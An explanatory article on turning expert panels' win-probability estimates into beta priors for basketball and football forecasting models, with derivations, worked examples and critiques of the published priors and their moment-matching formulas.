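# Turning an Expert Panel's Probability Estimates into Beta Priors

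## The beta distribution as a statement about an unknown probability

A beta prior from an expert panel is a beta distribution that summarizes what the experts believe about an unknown probability before anyone counts results. To build it, a statistician asks each expert how likely an event is, then chooses the beta distribution that matches the average and spread of the answers. Combining the prior with the counted results gives the posterior, an updated description of the unknown probability. For example, Maddox, Sides and Harvill (2022), in *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for National Basketball Association games*, polled 14 basketball experts to help estimate a team's chance of winning while a game is in progress.

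### Counting past results

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the home team's chance of winning when it has a given lead after a given number of seconds. The obvious estimate is the share of past games with the same lead at the same time that the home team won. George Lindsey did this for baseball in the 1960s, counting how often teams had won from the same inning and lead.

Write N for the number of past games in the state and n for the number that the home team won. If every such game is an independent trial with the same winning probability p, then n follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly n wins is

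C(N, n) · pⁿ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose which n of the N games are the wins. The observed rate n/N is the value of p that makes the record most probable, so statisticians call it the maximum likelihood estimate.

An observed rate is a poor estimate of a probability when the number of observations, N, is small. Deshpande and Jensen (2016), in *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning*, computed observed rates from seven seasons of professional basketball and found that home teams trailing by 18 points after five minutes won 100% of the time. Only one game in the data had reached that state, and the home team won it. The usual standard error of a rate r, √(r(1 − r)/N), is also zero when r is 1, so the estimate appears to have no margin of error.

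One remedy is to pool neighbouring states. Deshpande and Jensen pool all states within three seconds and two points of the one they want, a block called a window, reasoning that the chance of winning barely changes inside it. Pooling fails when the neighbouring states contain no games either. Maddox, Sides and Harvill (2022), in *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for college basketball*, had records of more than 30,000 games, and some windows still contained none.

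Another remedy is to fit a smooth formula to all states at once. In 1994 Hal Stern modelled the lead as a quantity that drifts at random, which gives an estimate for every state, including those that have never occurred. Deshpande and Jensen fitted his model and found that, compared with actual results, its estimates tended to be much too low when the home team was ahead and too high when it was behind. They attributed this mainly to fitting the model only to scores at the ends of the first three quarters. They wanted a compromise between the formula and the raw counts, and used a beta prior.

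### The beta distribution

A beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), describes an unknown number p between 0 and 1. Its two parameters must both be positive, and its density at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

with a constant in front that makes the total area under the curve equal to 1. The height of the curve at a single point is not a probability. Areas are: the area between 0.6 and 0.7 is the probability that p lies in that range. The mean and variance, as Bayes Rules!'s *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a textbook chapter, gives them, are

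mean = α/(α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))

The ratio of α to β determines the mean. For a given mean, a larger sum k = α + β makes a narrower curve. Beta(5,5) and Beta(20,20) both have mean 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.151 and 0.078.

Beta(1,1) is flat, so all values of p are equally plausible, and its standard deviation is 0.289. Maddox and colleagues use it when the score is tied or close. Beta(5,5) is a symmetric hump around 0.5, with about 96% of its area between 0.2 and 0.8. Maddox and colleagues assign Beta(19,7) to a home team that leads by 10 to 19 points between the sixth and twelfth minutes of a professional game. Its mean is 19/26, or 0.731, and its standard deviation is 0.085. Its peak is slightly higher than the mean, at 0.75, and its left tail is longer. About 98% of its area lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so a forecaster who holds this prior is nearly sure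 that the leading team is the favourite but fairly unsure by how much. For a home team trailing by the same margin, the prior is the mirror image, Beta(7,19).

### Updating on results

The beta distribution is popular for this job because of what happens when it meets binomial data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the observed record at each value of p. The prior contributes p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) and the record contributes pⁿ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ. Multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents, so the product is

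p^(α+n−1) · (1 − p)^(β+N−n−1)

which is the density of another beta distribution, again up to a constant. A prior of Beta(α, β) and a record of n wins in N games therefore give the posterior Beta(α + n, β + N − n). Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. The wins go onto α and the losses onto β, which is why people read the two parameters as imaginary wins and losses. Since the counts only add up, a forecaster can update season by season or all at once and reach the same posterior.

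The posterior mean is the usual choice for a single forecast:

(n + α)/(N + α + β)

A little algebra splits it into two parts:

posterior mean = k/(k + N) × α/k + N/(k + N) × n/N

Here α/k is the prior mean and n/N is the observed rate. The forecast is a weighted average of the two, with weight k/(k + N) on the prior mean. Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, calls k the effective sample size of the prior. He compares this average to the one for normally distributed measurements, which has the same form but uses precisions, the reciprocals of the variances, as weights.

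If a home team leads by 12 after ten minutes, the prior is Beta(19,7) and k is 26. Suppose, with counts invented for this example, that the record holds 20 such games and the home team won 17 of them. The posterior is Beta(36,10), with mean 36/46, or 0.783. A weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate gives the same forecast. The prior's weight is 26/46, or 0.565, and the data's weight is 0.435, so the forecast is 0.565 × 0.731 + 0.435 × 0.85, or 0.783. The observed rate of 85% raises the forecast about five percentage points above the prior mean, and the standard deviation falls from 0.085 to 0.060.

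The prior has less influence as data accumulate. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a later chapter of Bayes Rules!, gives several film-watchers a Beta(14,1) prior, with a mean of 93%, for the share of films that pass a simple test of how they portray women. One viewer checks 13 films, of which 46% pass, and ends with a posterior mean of 71%. Another checks 99 films with nearly the same pass rate and ends at 53%. Deshpande and Jensen's basketball prior has far more weight, with k = 350 for each window, but many of their windows contain more data than that. After 423 seconds, N was 4,018 for home teams trailing by ten and 17,724 for tied games, so the prior gets 8% of the weight in the first case and 2% in the second.

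In the 18-point case, the prior determines nearly all of the forecast. Maddox and colleagues' prior for a team leading by 15 or more in the first six minutes is Beta(54,6), so a home team 18 behind gets Beta(6,54), with a mean of 10%. Adding the single win gives Beta(7,54) and a forecast of 11.5% instead of 100%. A flat Beta(1,1) prior would have given two thirds, which is still far too high. When a game state has few observations, a prior helps only if it reflects some real knowledge about that state.

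When N is zero, the formula returns the prior mean. Maddox and colleagues overrode this in their college basketball model. For a window that no game had entered, they used the highest posterior probability of a home win if the home team was ahead and the lowest if it was behind, because such windows involve extreme leads for the time elapsed.

### Chance, and uncertainty about the chance

A forecast can involve two kinds of uncertainty. Even a forecaster who knew that p was exactly 0.75 could not tell who would win tonight. The University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty* calls this aleatory uncertainty, which comes from natural variation, as with the spin of a roulette wheel. A forecaster who does not know whether p is 0.65 or 0.85 also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Cook uses the term second-order uncertainty for not knowing a coin's parameter, as opposed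 to not knowing how the next toss will land. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness of a single game.

The width of a beta distribution represents only epistemic uncertainty. A forecaster with a Beta(1,1) prior and one with a Beta(5,5) prior both give the home team a 50% chance of winning the next game. If the home team wins, the first forecaster's estimate rises to 67% and the second's only to 55%, because the Beta(1,1) prior is wider.

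We observe wins and losses but never p, so it is hard to check whether a stated width is accurate. Deshpande and Jensen report posterior standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.007 for leads of up to ten points either way after 423 seconds, and no more than 0.035 for any state. The smaller figures are probably too small. The binomial model assumes independent games, but the count of 17,724 for tied games is more than twice the 8,365 games in the data set, so the same game must enter a window several times, once for each second it spends there, with the same result each time. A window spans seven seconds, so the correct values for these smaller figures could be up to about 2.6 times as large, which is still under two percentage points.

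Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured the effect of shared results. They invented a simplified football game, in which the ball moves one step left or right at random on each play, so that they could compute the true win probability in every state. They then tried to recover it from simulated games with a standard machine-learning method. With 4,101 games, about as many as in the real football data they were imitating, the shared results cut the effective amount of data in half. Intervals had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to cover the true value 90% of the time. A game state in real football has more features, so the problem there is presumably no easier. Even so, according to *Analytics, have some humility* (2023), the standard advice on whether to kick, punt or try for a first down is to choose the option with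 the highest estimated win probability, ignoring the uncertainty in the estimate.

### Scoring the forecasts

Since p can't be observed, forecasters judge probability estimates by comparing them with results. The usual measure in this literature is the Brier score, the average of (f − y)² over all forecasts, where f is the forecast probability and y is the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

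A short calculation connects the score to the two kinds of uncertainty. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. It is smallest when f equals p, so honest forecasts do best on average. At p = 0.75 the unavoidable part is 0.1875, and a forecast that is off by ten points adds only 0.01, so differences between two reasonable methods will look tiny next to the scores themselves. Bad estimates in rare states add more to the score. If a home team 18 points behind has a true 10% chance of winning, a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.90, against 0.09 for a forecast of 11.5%. But such states make up so little of any test set that a large error there may barely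 move the average.

### Where the prior comes from

A forecaster still has to choose α and β. Deshpande and Jensen set theirs by a rule of thumb that depends on the size of the lead. The alternative is to ask people who know the subject, which statisticians call expert elicitation. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, defines it as turning expert knowledge into probability distributions for uncertain quantities. It is common outside sport. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reviews its use in clinical trials, where the prior may describe how well a treatment works and trial data may be scarce, especially for rare diseases.

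In the usual form of elicitation, each expert helps to produce a distribution by saying which values are plausible and how plausible they are, which records the expert's own uncertainty. O'Hagan notes that some work asks only for a best estimate of the quantity. Maddox and colleagues' panel is an example, since each expert gave a single probability for each situation. The width of their beta priors therefore comes from the differences between experts' estimates.

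## Asking a panel for probabilities over a grid of conditions

To get a prior for every stage of a National Basketball Association (NBA) game, Maddox and colleagues asked 14 basketball experts for win probabilities under different conditions. They divided the game's 2,880 seconds into eight ranges of elapsed time, and each time range into three or four ranges of leads, which made a grid of 29 cells. For each cell, each expert gave one probability that a team with that lead at that time wins, regardless of which team is at home. The panel included people from NBA front offices, which choose players and negotiate contracts.

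The average and spread of the 14 answers determine the two parameters of the cell's beta prior. Maddox and colleagues publish the parameters as whole numbers, presumably rounded, but not the individual answers. About half of the cells appear below, with each prior's mean calculated from its parameters.

| Elapsed time (seconds) | Lead (points) | Prior | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–360 | 0–9 | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 |
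| 0–360 | 10–14 | Beta(18,9) | 0.67 |
| 0–360 | 15 or more | Beta(54,6) | 0.90 |
| 361–720 | 0–9 | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 |
| 361–720 | 10–19 | Beta(19,7) | 0.73 |
| 361–720 | 20 or more | Beta(34,3) | 0.92 |
| 1,441–2,160 | 10–14 | Beta(22,6) | 0.79 |
| 1,441–2,160 | 15–19 | Beta(15,2) | 0.88 |
| 1,441–2,160 | 20 or more | Beta(71,2) | 0.97 |
| 2,521–2,700 | 0–9 | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 |
| 2,521–2,700 | 10–14 | Beta(46,3) | 0.94 |
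| 2,701–2,820 | 5–9 | Beta(10,2) | 0.83 |
| 2,821–2,879 | 3–4 | Beta(10,2) | 0.83 |
| 2,821–2,879 | 10 or more | Beta(167,1) | 0.99 |

The cells get smaller towards the end of the game, when a given lead matters more. The smallest lead with a prior other than Beta(1,1) is ten points for the first 45 minutes and three points in the last minute.

Maddox, Sides and Harvill (2022), in *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for Division-I FBS college*, repeated the exercise for the top level of American college football. Their 14 experts included coaches from a major team and members of the media. The grid has 28 cells in six time ranges. Most of its boundaries are based on football scoring, where a field goal is worth three points and a touchdown usually brings seven.

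| Elapsed time (seconds) | Lead (points) | Prior | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | 0–7 | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 |
| 0–900 | 8–14 | Beta(21,10) | 0.68 |
| 0–900 | 15–28 | Beta(16,3) | 0.84 |
| 0–900 | 29 or more | Beta(59,1) | 0.98 |
| 1,801–2,700 | 8–14 | Beta(14,4) | 0.78 |
| 1,801–2,700 | 15–28 | Beta(13,1) | 0.93 |
| 2,701–3,300 | 4–7 | Beta(28,16) | 0.64 |
| 2,701–3,300 | 8–14 | Beta(27,8) | 0.77 |
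| 3,481–3,599 | 0 | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 |
| 3,481–3,599 | 1–3 | Beta(21,10) | 0.68 |
| 3,481–3,599 | 4–7 | Beta(18,5) | 0.78 |
| 3,481–3,599 | 11 or more | Beta(91,1) | 0.99 |

### Leaving out the home team

Both grids cover only leads. When the home team trails, Maddox and colleagues take the prior for the corresponding lead and swap α and β. If the leading team's chance p has a Beta(α, β) distribution, the trailing team's chance 1 − p has a Beta(β, α) distribution, because exchanging p and 1 − p in the density exchanges the exponents. The experts therefore have half as many questions to answer.

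The swap is exact only if playing at home makes no difference. Home teams won about 59% of the 7,376 games from which Maddox and colleagues built the NBA model, or odds of 1.44 to 1. If home advantage multiplied a team's odds by 1.44 at every stage, a home team leading by 12 after ten minutes would have an 80% chance of winning instead of 73%, and one trailing by 12 would have a 35% chance instead of 27%. The real error is probably smaller, since home advantage has less time to affect the result as the game goes on. Where many games have reached a state, their results correct most of the error. Maddox and colleagues also offer an adjusted version of each model that blends in the home team's pregame chance of winning, which restores some of the home advantage.

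### Jumps between neighbouring cells

For ties and close games, Maddox and colleagues use the flat prior Beta(1,1) instead of fitting one to the panel's answers. Fitting would produce Beta(1,1) only if the 14 answers averaged 50% and had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and experts seem unlikely to disagree that much about a team that leads by up to nine. A flat prior lets the real results determine the estimate, and close games supply plenty of them.

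The drawback of the flat region is that the prior changes abruptly at its edge. Between seconds 361 and 720, a lead of nine points gets Beta(1,1) and a lead of ten gets Beta(19,7), so one extra point raises the prior mean from 50% to 73%. The prior also becomes much narrower, and the chance that the leading team is really the underdog falls from 50% to less than 1%.

How much this affects a forecast depends on the number of games. Suppose, with invented counts, that teams had won 14 of 20 games from each lead. The forecasts would be 68% for nine points and 72% for ten. With 1,400 wins in 2,000 games, they would differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. The order can also reverse. With 32 wins in 40 games from each lead, the ten-point lead gets the lower forecast, 77% against 79%, because its prior has a mean below 80% and far more weight than the flat prior for nine points. In practice this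 particular jump does little harm, since Deshpande and Jensen's window for a ten-point deficit early in the game contained thousands of observations.

A jump in time is more worrying. After 360 seconds, a lead of 15 is in the cell for 15 points or more, with a prior mean of 90%. One second later it is in the cell for 10 to 19 points, with a prior mean of 73%. If the record at both moments were 25 wins in 30 games (again an invented count), the forecast would fall from 88% to 79% in a second, even though the team had kept its lead and had less time left to lose it. Few games have leads this large so early, so there is too little data to mask the jump.

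This happens because Maddox and colleagues change the lead ranges from one time range to the next and fit each cell separately. Within every time range of both tables, the prior means rise with the lead, presumably because the experts' answers did, but the method doesn't require this. The prior weight k = α + β changes erratically with the lead. Between seconds 1,441 and 2,160, it is 28 for leads of 10 to 14, 17 for leads of 15 to 19 and 73 for larger leads.

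A single cell also covers quite different situations. The same Beta(19,7) prior applies to a ten-point lead in the seventh minute and a 19-point lead in the twelfth, while the real results for each come from a window only five points and seven seconds wide. The prior therefore probably overstates the leading team's chances at one end of the cell and understates them at the other.

### Asking about one thing and counting another

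The score and the clock leave out much of what determines a football team's chance of winning. A team trailing by five points with a minute left has a much better chance if it has the ball near its opponent's goal line. Maddox and colleagues therefore sort the real football games by two other quantities.

The first quantity is the expected number of possessions left, which is the average of the two teams' paces multiplied by the share of the game that remains. A team's pace is an estimate of how many possessions it would have in a game against an opponent of average tempo. In 2021, Oklahoma State had a pace of 30.1 and Kansas State 22.4, so a game between them would have about 13 expected possessions left at half-time. The second is the expected score, which is the home team's expected lead after the current possession and the opponent's next one. A machine-learning model predicts it from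 details such as how far the ball is from the end zone.

Few coaches could say how often a team wins with an expected lead of four and 11 expected possessions left. Maddox and colleagues instead asked the panel about elapsed time and actual score, to keep the questions simple and get more replies. The forecast is still the posterior mean, but n and N come from games with similar expected possessions and expected score, and α and β come from the panel's grid cell for the elapsed time and actual score.

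Adding imaginary wins to real ones makes sense only if both describe the same probability, and here they may not. In the 2021 Big 12 Championship game, one of Maddox and colleagues' examples, the home team, Oklahoma State, trailed Baylor by five points with 80 seconds left but had four attempts to score from the two-yard line. The panel's cell for a five-point deficit at that time gives Beta(5,18), with a mean of 22%, because it averages over all teams that trail by that much, most of them in worse positions. If similar expected scores had led to 30 wins in 50 games (an invented count), the prior would lower the forecast from 60% to 48%.

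Maddox and colleagues' models put Oklahoma State above 50% at that point, so the real results must have outweighed the prior. (Baylor stopped all four attempts and won.) But the models' windows shrink as the game nears its end, and each covers a single state when two expected possessions are left. So the data are thinnest when possession of the ball matters most. Asking the panel separately about teams with and without the ball would have reduced the mismatch but doubled the number of questions.

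### How experts misread questions

A grid works only if the experts understand each cell in the same way. Individual answers can help to check this, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, includes those of its experts. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware under each of five conditions. In each condition, the group had help from an AI model, and the experts were told the hardest hacking puzzle that the model could solve. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes on the easiest puzzle and five and a half hours on the hardest. The answers are useful as a record of how a panel behaves, but not as a guide to present risk, because they date from early 2025 and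 concern models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

The organisers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted. Two of these could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two people after conversations following the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. The published answers come from seven people for the two easiest conditions and five for the others.

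The experts estimated each condition in two rounds. They read the material, entered an estimate with a short reason, discussed it for five minutes in one of two groups, and then revised it. For the first condition, one expert initially answered 75% and the other six answered between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, the expert who had answered 75% changed to 30%. The standard deviation of the seven answers fell from 18 percentage points to less than two, and their mean fell from 35% to 28%. Maddox and colleagues describe no discussion or second round for either of their panels.

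The two groups still disagreed after discussion. For the hardest puzzle, the final answers were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group and 38% and 38% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that puzzles are tidy, isolated problems, unlike real malware development. The five answers averaged 58%, which was not close to any expert's answer.

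The participants also asked whether the question meant that the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, and how good the victim's defences were. A basketball grid leaves similar details unspecified. An expert asked about a lead of 10 to 19 points may picture the middle of the range, or the smaller leads that occur more often. The expert may also imagine two evenly matched teams, or remember that a team 15 points ahead is usually the better one. The real results include that difference in quality, so experts who imagine equal teams will give probabilities that are too low.

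The order of the questions also matters. Some participants in the workshop felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. A form that lists leads from small to large probably has the same effect, so a steady rise in the panel's answers may be partly due to the layout.

In *What Do You Think?*, Coffey, West and colleagues (2020) asked 20 managers of household surveys how often various groups of people respond to an interviewer's attempt to reach them. The managers knew that the overall rate was 24%, but the researchers gave them no figures for subgroups because they feared the managers would cling to them. The managers found it easy to rank the groups but harder to settle on a first number. One might put every group between 20% and 40% while another used much higher figures. The managers mostly left questions outside their experience unanswered,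 and only three of the 20 responded for any category of how mail reaches an address. A win probability panel has an advantage in choosing a first number, since 50% is a natural reference point for a tied game between equal teams.

### The size of the grid

A grid with more cells allows finer distinctions but gives the experts more work, especially if each question asks for more than one number. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a later SaferAI study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine. The grid for a single attack scenario had ten quantities under five conditions each, or 50 estimates. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them, which made 200 numbers in each of two rounds. To shorten the list, the researchers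 skipped any step that attackers already had at least an 85% chance of completing without AI. For the thousands of estimates that all nine scenarios needed, they used language models playing the part of experts. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), recommends about five conditions per quantity.

The sports panels could cover 28 or 29 cells because each answer was a single number.

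A survey can also fix the probabilities and let the experts draw the cells. *Species Distribution Modeling with Expert Elicitation and Bayesian Calibration* (2022) describes a survey of where pikeperch, a fish, spawn. Each expert received a printed map and three crayons, and coloured the areas where the chance of spawning fell within a given band, such as 10–50% or 50–90%. The researchers tested the form on the director of the local fisheries region and revised it before sending it out. An expert can fill many map squares with a few crayon strokes, but a band 40 percentage points wide gives only a rough estimate for each square.

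### Tying the cells together

Fitting a separate prior to each cell ignores that the same experts answered for every cell. An expert who overrates leading teams probably does so throughout the grid. If game results show that the panel was too optimistic about 12-point leads, that ought to lower the estimates for 22-point leads, where there are fewer games to go by, but separate priors leave those estimates unchanged.

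A regression can connect the cells. Logistic regression, the usual choice for probabilities, assumes that the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), changes in a straight line with the conditions. In a simple version for basketball, at a fixed time,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × lead

so a single coefficient b determines the probability at every lead. Experts can't easily say what b should be. As *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) points out, a coefficient's meaning also changes with the type of regression, so it is more natural to ask for probabilities at chosen conditions and work back to the coefficients.

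*Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes a method, introduced by Bedrick and colleagues in 1996, for turning beta priors on probabilities into a prior on regression coefficients. The statistician chooses as many conditions as the regression has coefficients and obtains a separate beta prior for the probability at each. Changing variables from p to the log-odds multiplies each beta density by p(1 − p), which turns p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) into p^α · (1 − p)^β. Up to a constant, that is the probability of α wins and β losses. The statistician can therefore add α imaginary wins and β imaginary losses at each chosen condition to the real data and fit the regression to the combined record.

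The method would remove the jump between nine and ten points. If a lead of 15 represents the whole 10–19 range in the second six minutes, which has a Beta(19,7) prior, the curve through the prior mean has b = ln(19/7)/15, or about 0.067. It gives 65% for a lead of nine and 66% for a lead of ten. The curve also makes the two teams' probabilities add up to 100%, so a deficit of ten gets 34%. Adding a constant to the equation would allow for home advantage, but the panel would then have to answer a question about home teams.

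A regression curve may have the wrong shape. The same curve gives 79% for a 20-point lead, whereas the panel's prior mean for leads of 20 or more is 92%. The curve reaches 92% only at a lead of about 36 points, so one straight line in the log-odds cannot match both of the panel's answers. Polson and Sokolov met a similar problem in a simulated drug trial with 300 patients. Their prior added ten imaginary patients on placebo and ten at the highest dose, which narrowed the 95% intervals for the response rates by 3–6%. But with or without the prior, the regression estimated a response rate of more than 15% on placebo when the true rate was 10%, because the true response did not follow a straight line. More flexible curves fit better, but estimating them requires asking the panel more questions.

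Coffey and colleagues used regression to link each expert's answers before combining experts. They converted each manager's answers into coefficients, each the logarithm of the ratio of one group's odds to a reference group's odds, and averaged the coefficients over the panel. This cancels some disagreements about level. For example, if one manager gives two groups 20% and 40% and another gives them 60% and 80%, they differ by 40 points on each group, but both imply that the second group's odds are 2.67 times the first's. Coffey and colleagues still treated the coefficients as independent, because 20 respondents were too few to estimate how the coefficients vary together.

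Removing the jump at 360 seconds requires linking the priors across time. *Who Will Win It?* (Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis, 2019) links coefficients across time in a model of soccer matches, without using a panel. The model splits each match into 100 time frames, and the coefficients for each frame start from those of the previous frame but can drift from them. Estimates for rare situations, such as a red card in the first minute, can then draw on similar situations at other times. A panel's priors could be linked in the same way, so that the prior for a 15-point lead changed gradually.

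Some panels cannot fill in a grid. Hanson, Branscum and Johnson (2014), in *Informative g-Priors for Logistic Regression*, note that experts are often confident about the population as a whole but not about its many subgroups. Their method needs only a beta distribution for the overall probability and builds a prior for all the coefficients to match it. In basketball, the panel would estimate only how often home teams win, and the effect of a lead would be estimated from game data.

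## Matching the mean and variance of the panel's answers

The panel gives 14 answers for each cell. Moment matching picks the beta distribution with the same mean and variance as those answers. Karl Pearson introduced the general method in the 1890s, and it suits the beta distribution because a mean and a variance are just enough to determine its two parameters, α and β.

### Deriving the formulas

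Let m be the mean of the answers and s² their sample variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from m divided by one less than the number of experts. Setting these equal to the mean and variance of Beta(α, β) gives two equations:

m = α/(α + β)

s² = αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))

Since k = α + β, the first equation becomes α = mk. The rest of k is β, so β = (1 − m)k. Substituting both into the second equation gives

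s² = m(1 − m)k² / (k²(k + 1)) = m(1 − m)/(k + 1)

because k² cancels. Multiplying both sides by k + 1 and dividing by s² gives k + 1 = m(1 − m)/s², so

k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

α = mk

β = (1 − m)k

The quantity m(1 − m) is the largest average squared distance from the mean that numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m can have, and they reach it only when every one of them is 0 or 1. So k + 1 is roughly the ratio of the greatest possible disagreement to the actual disagreement. If the standard deviation halves and the mean stays the same, k + 1 quadruples. Anyone who uses the formula therefore assumes that disagreement is the right measure of uncertainty, which is open to doubt.

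Alexander and Mortveit (2026), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, derive the same formulas for the opposite purpose, simulating experts who disagree by a chosen amount. They start from a mean and a standard deviation and draw each expert's answer from the matching beta distribution. They also show that at most one beta distribution matches, because m(1 − m)/(k + 1) decreases as k grows and so equals a given s² for at most one value of k.

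Maddox and colleagues print longer versions in both their basketball and football papers. In the notation used here, they are

α = −m(m² − m + s²)/s²

β = (m − 1)(m² − m + s²)/s²

The bracket equals s² − m(1 − m), which is −ks² because k = (m(1 − m) − s²)/s². Substituting −ks² for the bracket turns the first line into mk and the second into (1 − m)k, so the two versions are the same.

### One cell worked through

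Suppose 14 experts gave these answers for a team that leads by 10 to 19 points in the second six minutes. The answers are invented, because the real ones are unpublished:

0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90

They add up to 10.24, so m = 10.24/14 = 0.731. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.0980, and dividing by 13 gives s² = 0.00754, a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Then

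m(1 − m) = 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.1964

k = 0.1964/0.00754 − 1 = 25.1

α = 0.731 × 25.1 = 18.3

β = 0.269 × 25.1 = 6.7

The published prior for this cell is Beta(19,7). Its small difference from Beta(18.3, 6.7) hardly matters, since the two priors give forecasts of 78.3% and 78.4% for a record of 17 wins in 20 games.

Some software calculates the variance by dividing by the number of answers instead of by one less than that number. Here that would raise k from 25.1 to 27.1, so anyone trying to reproduce a published prior needs to know which divisor was used.

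*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes an R package that can be used to check the arithmetic. For a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the package returns α = 7.6125 and β = 14.1375. By hand, 0.35 × 0.65/0.01 − 1 is 21.75, and 35% of that is 7.6125. Unlike with a sports panel, a single expert states both the mean and the standard deviation, so the spread describes that expert's own uncertainty.

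### Reading the published priors backwards

A reader can also recover the mean and standard deviation of the panel's answers from a published α and β, since m = α/k and s² = m(1 − m)/(k + 1). The table lists the results for several cells from the two grids.

| Sport | Elapsed time (seconds) | Lead (points) | Prior | k | Panel mean | Panel standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
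| Basketball | 361–720 | 10–19 | Beta(19,7) | 26 | 73.1% | 8.5 |
| Basketball | 1,441–2,160 | 10–14 | Beta(22,6) | 28 | 78.6% | 7.6 |
| Basketball | 1,441–2,160 | 15–19 | Beta(15,2) | 17 | 88.2% | 7.6 |
| Basketball | 2,701–2,820 | 5–9 | Beta(10,2) | 12 | 83.3% | 10.3 |
| Basketball | 2,701–2,820 | 15 or more | Beta(328,2) | 330 | 99.4% | 0.4 |
| Football | 1,801–2,700 | 29 or more | Beta(126,1) | 127 | 99.2% | 0.8 |
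| Football | 3,301–3,480 | 1–3 | Beta(29,18) | 47 | 61.7% | 7.0 |
| Football | 3,481–3,599 | 1–3 | Beta(21,10) | 31 | 67.7% | 8.3 |

The experts seem to have agreed fairly well. Among the fitted priors, the largest standard deviation of their answers is 10.3 percentage points in basketball, in the cells with Beta(10,2), and 9.7 percentage points in football, in the cell with Beta(15,7). The Beta(1,1) rows don't show how well the experts agreed, because Maddox and colleagues set those priors by rule.

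Two basketball cells between seconds 1,441 and 2,160 help explain why the prior weight changes so erratically with the lead. The experts' answers had the same standard deviation, 7.6 points, for leads of 10 to 14 and leads of 15 to 19. But m(1 − m) is 0.168 at the first cell's mean of 78.6% and only 0.104 at the second cell's mean of 88.2%, so the weight is 28 in the first cell and 17 in the second. For leads of 20 or more, the experts were nearly unanimous, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the weight rose to 73.

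Beta(328,2) requires the experts' answers to agree very closely. For example, if ten experts had answered 99% and four had answered 100%, the result would have been Beta(319,2). So 14 people whose answers all lie within about one percentage point of each other can produce a prior equivalent to 330 imaginary games.

The parameters in these rows are rounded, so the 1 in Beta(126,1) could stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and the panel's standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. For Beta(19,7), the possible range is only 8.3 to 8.7 points.

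### When a solution exists

The parameters of a beta distribution must be positive. When m lies strictly between 0 and 1, α and β have the same sign as k, and k is positive only if s² is less than m(1 − m). The variance must also be above zero, since the formula divides by it. If all 14 experts give the same answer, no beta distribution matches, because even a very narrow one has some width. The full condition is therefore

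0 < s² < m(1 − m)

Xue, Zito and Miller (2024), in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, prove an equivalent condition that gives the range of possible means for a given variance. The mean m must be less than ½√(1 − 4s²) away from ½. For example, if the standard deviation s is 30 percentage points, 4s² is 0.36 and the mean must lie between 10% and 90%.

Maddox and colleagues state a weaker condition. Both papers, including Maddox and colleagues' football version, require only that

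(m − 1) · m · (m² − m + s²) ≠ 0

This product is zero when m is 0 or 1, or when s² equals m(1 − m). It isn't zero when s² is greater than m(1 − m), so the condition allows that case, even though k, α and β are then all negative. The two original equations allow it too, because the negative values satisfy them. But α and β must be positive, because if either is zero or less, the area under the density curve is infinite and no constant can scale it to 1. The condition also allows a variance of zero.

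Only a very unusual panel would make α and β negative. Suppose ten experts answered 100% and four answered 0%. Then m(1 − m) is 0.204 and s² is 0.220, so k is −0.071, α is −0.051 and β is −0.020. If the team then won one game, a program that didn't check for negative values would calculate a forecast of (1 − 0.051)/(1 − 0.071), or 102%.

The parameters can be negative only because the sample variance is calculated by dividing by 13 instead of 14, so it can slightly exceed m(1 − m) when nearly all the answers are 0 or 1. In a panel of 14, a single answer of 50% prevents this. All the published parameters are positive, so the weak condition caused no problems.

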